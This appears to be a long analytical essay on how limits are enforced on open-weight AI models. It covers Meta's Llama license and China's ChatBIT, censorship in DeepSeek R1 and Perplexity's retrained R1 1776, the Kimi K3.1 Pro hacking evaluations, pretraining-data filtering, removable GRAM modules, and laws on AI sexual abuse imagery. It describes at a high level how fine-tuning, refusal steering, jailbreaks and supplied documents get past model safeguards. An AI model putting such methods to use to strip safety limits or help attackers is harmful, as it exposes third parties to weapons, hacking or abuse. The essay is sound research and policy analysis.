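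Peter Henderson, one of the researchers behind the 2023 experiment, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, examined this question in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They argue that copyright largely does not cover model weights, which leaves it unclear whether a developer has anything to license. A claim for breach of contract may also fail, because US federal copyright law can override state contract claims that would create similar rights. They expect courts to be least likely to enforce bans on building competing models, and somewhat more likely to enforce bans on harmful uses. Users were regularly breaking such terms when the two wrote in December 2024. Some companies had suspended accounts, but according to Henderson and Lemley no developer, including Meta, had sued for damages or an injunction over a violation.

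Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly, rather than have courts simply give developers stronger rights. Such bans would also cover people who have a copy of the weights but never agreed to the license. Strict enforcement of license terms could discourage research and competition, and it would let a private company decide which uses of AI are acceptable.

A license can still influence people who would rather not challenge it in court. A large company's lawyers will read the terms and probably tell it to comply, and a cloud provider can cite them when it refuses a customer. Meta's ban on military use shows how these users differ from those Meta cannot reach.

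### Chinese military researchers and the ban on military use

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool on an early version of Llama. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. In a paper published that June, the researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had adapted for dialogue and question answering on military subjects. They wanted it to help gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Reuters could not confirm how capable the system was.

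Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorized and broke its acceptable use policy. It also argued that a single outdated model mattered little when China was investing heavily in its own AI.

Both replies may be correct, but neither gave Meta any control over ChatBIT. Meta could declare the license terminated, which would oblige the researchers to delete the model, but it could not check whether they did. A judgment from a California court would have been hard to enforce against a Chinese military institute. The case came to light because the researchers had published a paper, and a team that kept its work secret would have been much harder to find.

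A few days later, Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use, making Llama available to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The contractors had reason to want Meta's permission because they have reputations and government contracts to protect and can be sued in California. The ban seems to have had the most effect on users who were willing to obey it, while the Chinese researchers had gone ahead without permission. Meta kept the general ban in the Llama 4 policy.

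Meta's clear written ban, which the company publicly confirmed, did not stop a user outside its reach. The episode isn't evidence that Llama gave the Chinese army an important advantage, because the researchers could have chosen another open-weight model, and within a few months Chinese companies were publishing some of the strongest ones.

### What Meta releases now

Meta has continued to publish weights under a new brand. On August 10, 2026, it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that people can run on their own machines. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower US barriers to open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones, and that the company planned more releases soon. In October, Meta published the weights of a far larger model.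 Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion weights, with 42 billion active at a time, and can run on a high-end Apple desktop computer.

Meta has also changed its licensing, at least for the smaller model. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, the license OpenAI chose for gpt-oss. Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, so a military institute can build on Muse Glimmer without breaching the license. Meta's developer website lists Muse Glimmer alongside Llama 3 and Llama 4, whose policies still ban military use.

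## DeepSeek R1: a state's content rules removed by a foreign company

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones on reasoning tasks. When people asked it about Taiwan or Tibet, it often gave the Chinese government's position. Within a month Perplexity, an AI search company in San Francisco, released a retrained version that answered such questions. Others had already removed limits from Llama 2 in a similar way, but the limit Perplexity removed came from a government's rules, and many people outside China welcomed its removal.

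### What the Chinese rules require

Seven Chinese regulators, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures on generative AI on July 10, 2023. They had published a draft for public comment that April, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The law firm Han Kun (2023) judged that the regulators revised the draft substantially after the comments, making it more tolerant of immature services.

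The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's English text, requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the state's official list of social ideals. The same article forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, undermines national unity or social stability, or harms the nation's image. It also forbids content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, and requires providers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy. The article therefore combines limits that most countries would accept with limits on political speech that many countries protect.

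The Measures cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The text regulates services and does not mention publishing weights. DeepSeek published R1's weights and also offered the model through its own app and API.

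A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with regulators. Officials can inspect it and require the provider to explain where its training data came from. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, report it, and correct the problem through measures such as retraining the model. This duty gives companies a reason to build the limits into the model's weights as well as into a filter. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China with safety requirements for these services, took effect in November 2025.

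### The app and the weights

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that filters on DeepSeek's servers monitored requests and answers in the company's app, and could interrupt or overwrite a reply on a sensitive subject. The API had a similar limit. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, of 646 politically sensitive prompts sent to the API, some returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

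People who downloaded R1 avoided these filters, but the model's training still affected its answers. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested the model itself in *R1dacted* and believed it was the first to censor political subjects even when run privately. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 rarely refused outright. In 97.3% of cases it gave a stock answer favorable to China, and it skipped the written reasoning it normally produces first.

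The researchers chose prompts that R1 had censored, so this collection does not show how often R1 censored sensitive questions in general. To measure that, they generated 30 new questions on each of 96 subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects. But they found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarize or translate articles on sensitive subjects. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output censored at most 0.3% of the original prompts.

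The language of the questions also mattered. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports a test in which the nonprofit SpeechMap put 50 China-sensitive questions to several models. In Chinese, DeepSeek's earlier V3 model fully answered 52% of them, R1 answered 30%, and R1-0528, an update from May 2025, answered 2%, or one question. The update remained relatively open in English. China Media Project suspects that the government pressed for tighter control as officials adopted the model, which 72 local governments were using by the end of February. The timing fits this explanation but isn't direct evidence of an order.

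### Measuring agreement with the Chinese government

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, has tried to measure how much Chinese models repeat official positions. Its first test used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI compares each answer with a set of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of those points that the model agrees with. An answer that agreed with one of four talking points would score 25%.

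In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models CAISI tested. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the later V3.1 model aligned with party talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot, which aligned with party talking points in about 26% of its Chinese responses, similar to R1-0528, and 7% of its English ones. CAISI had added questions and talking points by then, so these scores can't be compared with the September ones.

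The score captures propaganda better than refusals, because a flat refusal that repeats no talking point would presumably add nothing to it. A score of 26% therefore does not mean that a model censors a quarter of its answers. Pan and Xu (2026) measured refusals directly in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. On 145 political questions, Chinese models refused more often than foreign ones, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or markets can't fully explain it.

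CAISI has a stake in its DeepSeek results, which the US commerce secretary used to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But the academic studies, which used different questions and methods, also found political censorship in Chinese models.

### R1 1776

Perplexity released its version, R1 1776, in mid-February 2025, naming it after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to its model card, the company wanted to remove Communist Party censorship and provide "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" while preserving R1's reasoning ability. Perplexity published the new weights for anyone to download.

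Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages about censored subjects. Human reviewers and AI judges assessed whether the answers were evasive or overly sanitized. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the original R1 censored about 85% of the sensitive questions and R1 1776 censored none. General ability barely changed, with the two versions scoring within a few tenths of a percent of each other on three standard tests of language and mathematics. On a fourth, a high-school mathematics competition, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%.

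Naseh and colleagues later put all 10,030 of their prompts to R1 1776 and found no refusals or stock answers. They also compared its accuracy on 600 prompts with that of the original R1, which they got to answer through a workaround that didn't change its weights. One AI judge preferred the original's answers 58% of the time and another 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. AI judges make mistakes, but the result suggests that Perplexity's retraining may have made the model less accurate as well as more willing to answer.

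China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) found that R1 1776 had improved mainly in English. When testers asked in Chinese, it still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China and praised the government's conduct in Xinjiang. Naseh and colleagues used English prompts, so the two findings are compatible. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) adds that compressing Perplexity's model could significantly change its behavior and undermine claims that it was uncensored. Compression matters in practice because the full model has 671 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer.

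### Removing censorship and removing safety limits

Anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square, just as they can train away its refusal to explain how to build a bomb. The weights don't record who chose either rule or whether the process was fair.

Naseh and colleagues distinguish "global" censorship, which is common to all the major models they compared, from "local" censorship, which is particular to one model and reflects its owner's policies. The distinction helps identify political censorship, but it is based on agreement among developers, not on whether the public had a voice. A limit could therefore count as local even if one country chose it by a fair vote, or as global even if a few companies settled on it in private.

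The Chinese regulators at least invited public comment, although that is weak evidence of consent in a country that restricts criticism of the government. Perplexity chose the replacement answers itself. It did not disclose exactly where they came from, as The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* points out. In *Report*, a Hugging Face discussion, the user c0rnP1ex called the new model anti-China propaganda. In another discussion, *Thank you, Perplexity*, a user replied to critics that Perplexity had created a separate model and left the original alone, a defense that people who publish versions of Llama without refusals could also use.

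Whoever holds a model's weights can remove its political limits and keep its safety limits. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports a method that cut political refusals in one of Alibaba's Qwen models from 92% to 24%, while the model still scored 99% on a safety test. The method can also add refusals on chosen subjects. Naseh and colleagues included only 30 censored examples about Taiwan in a small model's training data, and the model then censored its responses to 95.5% of their test questions about Taiwan.

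Outsiders can also mistake censorship for safety. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether models would help with information operations and found that Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. To find out why, it also tested models on 50 factual claims critical of China, and concluded that political censorship accounted for part of the apparent caution of models from two Chinese developers.

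The two kinds of limit differ most clearly in who is likely to suffer when they are removed. Removing a model's refusal to help with a nerve agent may harm people who had no say, whereas removing censorship about Tiananmen lets readers learn what happened and costs a government some control over what they know. A historical account does not give anyone the means to kill people, and newspapers in many countries print it freely, though that government might argue that such information harms others by threatening social stability.

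This difference depends on what a rule forbids, whoever wrote it. The Chinese Measures also restrict ethnic hatred and privacy violations, and removing those limits could hurt third parties. Some company rules are disputed too. For example, many people OpenAI surveyed wanted it to relax its ban on tailored political messages.

Refusals of either kind are easy to remove. CAISI noted in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well. DeepSeek's safety refusals were weak even when no one had retrained the model to remove them. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

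Political slant is harder to remove than a refusal. Removing a refusal exposes what a model learned in training, but a model trained on censored sources may never have learned the facts, or may have learned the official version of them. *Refusal Steering* acknowledges that a model without its political refusals still answers from its original training. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of which had built on Chinese models. They found none completely free of official framing, which persisted even in versions that developers had "uncensored". Their study was qualitative, so it does not measure how common the problem is.

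Some of this slant comes from models' training text, so no developer has to add it deliberately. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more positively when answering in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Multi-part case study on China's media*, reports this pattern in two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus. A state that controls what people publish can therefore affect models in much the way data filtering does, and the effect can remain after a model's refusals are removed.

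### Where the Chinese rules still hold

Even after Perplexity released R1 1776, a company offering it to the Chinese public would have to meet the same content requirements as DeepSeek. If the company refused, regulators could order it to suspend the service. They could also have a noncompliant foreign service blocked. By November 2025, companies had registered 611 generative AI services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. A researcher in China who used R1 1776 privately would not breach the Measures, though other laws might apply.

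The rules also influenced answers abroad, where they had no legal force, because some companies used R1 without retraining it. The American chipmaker Nvidia began offering it to businesses on January 30, 2025. China Media Project found no sign that Nvidia had adapted the trial version, which repeated official Chinese positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang. According to its product information, Nvidia left such changes to the developers using its service.

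CEIAS asked the models about politically sensitive topics in countries other than China, such as human rights or the treatment of minorities. Kimi switched to party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some of the answers never mentioned the country in the question.

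## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: removing a capability before release

The limits on Llama and R1 affected how those models responded, and people with the weights could retrain them to respond differently. A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject, so that retraining has little to uncover. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tried this with hacking in October 2026. It left security material out of part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and published test results with and without the removal. The version it released still solved about four fifths of the hacking tasks.

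### What Kimi K3 could do

Moonshot launched the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined K3's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, placed K3 well behind the strongest American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In June, GLM-5.2 had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

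One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. The benchmark measures how far a model gets, from crashing V8, through reading and changing its memory, to running any code the attacker likes (arbitrary code execution). K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the final stage, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

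The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no active defenders and contained a route deliberately left for the attacker.

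K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in these tests. It was held back mainly by its limited skill, so an attacker who downloaded it would have had few refusals to train away.

Moonshot's license did little to restrain attackers either. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that people may use, modify and distribute K3. According to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to internal use, which the license defines as use that gives third parties no access to the software, its outputs or its capabilities.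 These terms protect Moonshot's business, and a criminal group running K3 on its own computers would probably not trigger them, though its attacks would still break computer crime laws. The file's 1.5-terabyte size may have kept out more people than the license did.

### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pre-training. Moonshot relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The tasks came from hundreds of fields.

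Moonshot found that the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as this training increased. According to Maier's (2026) summary of the announcement in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the ability came from security material in the mid-training data (text used between pre-training and the final stages) and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

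Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed vulnerabilities in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's protections switched on. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version Moonshot released solved 81.0%. The older K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

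The new training therefore raised the score by about 57 points with the security material and by about 48 points without it, so removing that material eliminated only a sixth of the improvement. Removing it also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The higher failure rate could matter to an attacker who needs to break one particular program, but much less to one who can choose among many targets.

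AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot explained the decision by saying it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It considered K3.1 Pro acceptable because closed models that had been public for at least three months were still better at hacking. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, such as organizations that need to check software nobody has reviewed in years. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

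Moonshot's rule is relative, so the company can release more dangerous models as closed ones improve. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open models had a similar weakness. A citizens' panel might prefer a fixed limit, such as a ban on open-weight models that can break into a small company's network without human help. K3 had arguably exceeded that limit in July, before Moonshot removed anything.

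### Tests by outsiders

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also found that K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking than K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that scores rose from 58% for K3 to 95% for K3.1 Pro on a version of CyberGym, a benchmark about software vulnerabilities, and from 41% to 64% on Artificial Analysis's broader Cyber Index. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, an open-weight rival, scored lower than K3.1 Pro on the Cyber Index, with 57%, but higher on Moonshot's own test, with 85.7%. It is unclear, then, whether the removal kept K3.1 Pro from becoming the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

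Artificial Analysis ran these tests before Moonshot published the weights, which appeared on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone with enough hardware can now train the model on the kind of material that Moonshot left out. Outside researchers do not seem to have published such an experiment yet, so the effort needed to recover the missing 9.5 points is hard to estimate. It would take more hardware than retraining Llama 2 did, because the model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. But an attacker may have little reason to retrain the model, since the unaltered version already solves 81% of the tasks.

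### Why general coding skill was enough

Writing an exploit is largely programming. In Moonshot's test, the model had to read unfamiliar code, work out how a flaw made the program misbehave, write something to trigger it, run it, study the result and try again. Ordinary debugging takes nearly all the same steps. Moonshot kept the coding tasks because they make the model useful, and K3.1 Pro became much better than K3 at this kind of work. Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 13% and K3.1 Pro at 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete long programming jobs.

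Writing exploits does require some specialized knowledge, such as how to get around memory protections. The drop from 90.5% to 81.0% roughly measures how much the removed material contributed beyond general skill. It may understate that contribution because the test provided a hint and the source code. An attacker often has neither and would have to find the flaw first.

Moonshot's comparison leaves other explanations open. K3.1 Pro started from K3, and Moonshot removed security material only from mid-training and reinforcement learning, so the model kept whatever it had learned about security in pre-training. Moonshot may also have missed some of the material it meant to remove. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to train a model from scratch without security text. That would be extremely expensive at Moonshot's scale, but researchers have trained much smaller models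 from scratch without biology text.

### Leaving biology out from the start

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch to see whether filtering the pre-training text would produce a limit that survives retraining. The researchers came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, UK AISI and the University of Oxford. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 550 billion tokens of text. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

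The filter had two stages. First, a program searched the training text for telltale terms that Llama 3.3 had extracted from 24,453 documents about sensitive biology. About 92% of the pre-training documents passed this search. A small classifier, trained on examples labeled by experts, could then examine the rest and keep those it judged harmless. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped everything the search had caught, about 8% of the pre-training documents. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

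The researchers tested the models on questions about weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. Many such questions are easy to guess. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which a model could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtering did not noticeably reduce their performance on other subjects or on common-sense reasoning.

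The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the same sensitive documents that had supplied the search terms, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, and held out more than ten times longer than models with the best protections that developers can add after pre-training.

One of those protections was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material. Before any fine-tuning, it worked about as well as filtering. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the sensitive questions did not change. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing biology knowledge by accident.

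Ten thousand steps is still not a large obstacle, since the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be harder. The sensitive documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they covered fairly harmless biology. Material about actual weapons might be much harder to put together. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet understands well how the effort of collecting such data relates to how well an attack works.

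### Facts that somebody else supplies

An attacker could also get around filtering without retraining the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models questions along with a scientific paper's summary that contained the answer, the models did well, because they had kept their general ability to read and reason. An attacker could do the same by pasting in a document or connecting the model to a search engine.

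How much this matters depends on what the attacker can already find. If an attacker can find the dangerous information with a search engine, the model adds little, though it might still help a novice understand a technical paper or combine details from several. Filtering protects best against people who lack the information and don't know where to get it.

Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied passages, so the researchers combined it with filtering. The combination resisted several kinds of attack better than either method alone. However, no model they tested resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the passages.

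It is also unclear how well the main result applies to leading models. The researchers' models were small and weak compared with current ones, and multiple-choice questions do not show whether someone could build a weapon with a model's help. OpenAI also filtered the pre-training data for gpt-oss, but this seemed to remove little of the model's ability in biology. OpenAI's filter may have caught less, leaving enough biology-related text for a large model to learn from.

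### Why facts are easier to leave out than skills

A specific scientific fact often appears in only a few documents. If a developer removes them from the training text, the model may be unable to work out the fact from what remains. For example, a model can't deduce from general biology which mutation researchers observed in a particular virus. It would have to learn that from a paper about the virus or from someone who had read one.

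A model learns a skill like debugging from millions of documents and tasks, most of them harmless. A developer who removed them all would have a model that can't program. If the developer removed only the examples labeled as security, the model could still learn nearly everything it needs for security work from the rest.

Hacking also involves facts, such as the details of a known flaw, and biology also involves skills, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. A model that reasons better may also need fewer facts, since it can work out some of the missing ones from general principles. A filter that works on a small model could therefore be less effective on a much larger one, unless missing facts matter more as models grow. Research on removable modules offers some evidence that they do matter more.

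### Modules that a developer can take out

In 2025, before most of this work on modules, UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reviewed ways to protect open-weight models. The most important techniques it listed included careful selection of training data and audits in which testers have full access to the weights. It described training a finished model to resist tampering as much less promising, because attackers could still easily undo that training.

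Filtering also withholds knowledge from people with a good reason to have it. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need the same virology as someone making a weapon. A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but each additional one would need its own expensive pre-training.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, called GRAM, for getting several such models from a single training run. Most of the researchers are from AE Studio, an AI company, and two are from Anthropic. GRAM divides each of a model's layers into a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. A layer's output is the core's output plus the outputs of whichever modules the developer has switched on.

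During training, a label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model change. When a batch is about virology, the core and the virology module both process it, and the training program always adjusts the module but only sometimes adjusts the core. Knowledge of virology therefore tends to collect in the module. On general text, the program always adjusts the core and sometimes switches on a random module as well, so that the core learns to work with or without one. To remove virology from the finished model, the developer deletes the virology module.

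In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on general text and code, and on smaller collections about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that served as an example of specialized code. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as training a separate model without that subject, and the model's general performance stayed close to normal. Ordinary filtering needed five times as much computing power to produce five models with different combinations of subjects. They also tested a method that suppresses knowledge after training, but a small amount of fine-tuning reversed most of its effect.

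The researchers scored how well a model predicts text on a subject by the share of ordinary training that would give the same performance. For example, a model that scores 0.6 on virology predicts virology text as well as a normal model does after 60% of its training. In one experiment, only half of the sensitive text was labeled, as might happen when a developer can't check everything. GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85, where lower is better. Filtering did worse because the unlabeled documents went into the general training text. With GRAM, much of what the model learned from those documents apparently still ended up in the modules.

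The score for the removed subject is as high as 0.60 partly because predicting any text depends heavily on ordinary knowledge of language, which the model keeps. This matters less in bigger models, where more of the improvement in prediction comes from knowledge of the subject. Between 50 million and 5 billion weights, both filtering and GRAM removed a subject more effectively as the models grew. This is evidence against the worry that larger models will fill in what is missing, though the largest model tested had less than one five-hundredth as many weights as K3.1 Pro.

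These results also don't show that GRAM could have removed K3's hacking skill. For cybersecurity, the researchers used academic papers and measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into anything. Their fine-tuning attack used about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than the 300 million in the biology experiment. They also had not tested the effect of further training by the developer after pre-training, which is when K3.1 Pro gained most of its hacking ability. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly.

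For subjects that can be separated, GRAM would let a developer publish the weights without the dangerous modules and keep the full model on its own servers for approved laboratories. The public could then decide who should have access to the full model, and the developer, which still controls that access, would check users' identities.

### Which public bounds could work this way

This approach suits a bound if breaking it requires particular information that the model cannot easily work out and the user cannot easily supply. A ban on giving out the protocol for making a dangerous pathogen is a fairly good example. The developer could leave the protocol and the papers closest to it out of the training data, and someone who downloaded the model would then have to find good material and train the model on it. The bound would still fail if the user already had the protocol and only wanted help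 following it.

Removing a capability before release is less suited to enforcing a ban on helping people break into computers. A developer can leave collections of working exploits out of the training data, which would make some attacks harder. But K3.1 Pro's results suggest that a model good enough at ordinary programming will be able to write many exploits anyway. To enforce a strict ban, the developer would probably have to make the model worse at programming or keep its weights private.

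Developers can't enforce rules about impartiality, honesty or tone by leaving a subject out of a model's training. A model that can explain both sides of a dispute can also argue for one of them. A dishonest answer may require the same facts as an honest one, and a model that has learned to write politely has usually learned enough language to be rude. OpenAI's survey asked about many such matters, including how a model should treat political views or express uncertainty. Developers can still train a model to behave as the public prefers on these questions.

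Some experiments support this distinction. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which researchers filtered toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen the harmful text. The earlier researchers suggested that a model may have to learn what harmful behavior looks like to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true of tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, but not of precise scientific knowledge. Their hypothesis rests on only a few studies of fairly small models.

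OpenAI's rule against tailored political manipulation shows why many bounds can't be enforced by removing a capability before release. Writing the letter to John takes the same persuasive skill as writing a cover letter or a charity appeal, and the neighbor supplies the facts about John's insecurities. A developer couldn't prevent the letter by removing text from the training data without also making the model a poor writer.

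Even when filtering the training data is a good way to enforce a limit, someone has to turn the public's decision into a list of documents to remove. A panel might vote to exclude nerve agents, but engineers would then have to decide how much pesticide chemistry to exclude too, since some of it is closely related. They would also need the panel's decision before training began, so a later vote could affect only the developer's next model.

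Governments could use the same method for censorship. If a developer removed independent accounts of Tiananmen Square from the pre-training text, anyone who wanted to undo the censorship would have to collect the missing history and teach it to the model. That would be much easier than collecting material about weapons, because historians have published so much of this history.

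## Sexual images of real people and children: laws on makers, hosts and users

Few limits on AI have as much public support as the ban on making sexual images of children, or of adults who have not consented. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives voted 409 to 2 for a bill against publishing such images of real people. *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), reports a poll in which 82% of UK adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. The IWF is a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to get them removed.

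Since 2022, people have been able to download models that can make these images, and no government can recall the copies. Lawmakers have instead targeted the people who make and trade altered models, the sites that distribute models or images, and the people who use the models.

### Stable Diffusion

In August 2022 Stability AI, a London company, released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. Anyone could download the weights and run them on a good home computer. The license prohibited using the model to exploit or harm children. The developers also supplied a filter that checked each finished picture and blacked out any it classified as sexual, but the filter was a separate program that people running the model at home could leave out.

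For the second version, released that November, Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data. Many users complained that the new model was worse at drawing people, and some kept using the older one. Stability AI loosened the filter in its next update a few weeks later.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of image links that Stable Diffusion's developers had used to train it, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the nonprofit behind the list, withdrew it and later published a cleaned version. Runway, a company that had helped develop Stable Diffusion, removed a popular early version of the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, but copies remained elsewhere.

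Users meanwhile fine-tuned the model and shared their versions. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making pictures of particular real people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models were made to depict women. Many of their makers advertised them for making sexual images, though not all the models were for that purpose.

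### The UK offense: possessing a model made for abuse

It was already a crime in the UK to make, possess or distribute abuse images of children, including images made with AI, but it was legal to possess a model trained to produce them. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) explains that offenders were training ordinary image models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the results at a large profit. The IWF had found one web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

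The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offense to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a file of model weights should qualify. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offense, directors who agreed to it are also liable. The offense also covers UK nationals and companies acting abroad.

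The offense depends on why someone made or adapted the model. Stable Diffusion can produce illegal images, but its developers made it for general use, and the factsheet says the offense will not criminalize AI developers. A person who fine-tunes it to produce abuse images commits the offense, as does anyone who knowingly keeps a copy of the fine-tuned model. Prosecutors may find the purpose hard to prove from the weights alone, but they could use the training images, the file's name or how its maker advertised it. Defendants who claim they didn't know what the file was have to prove that they didn't know.

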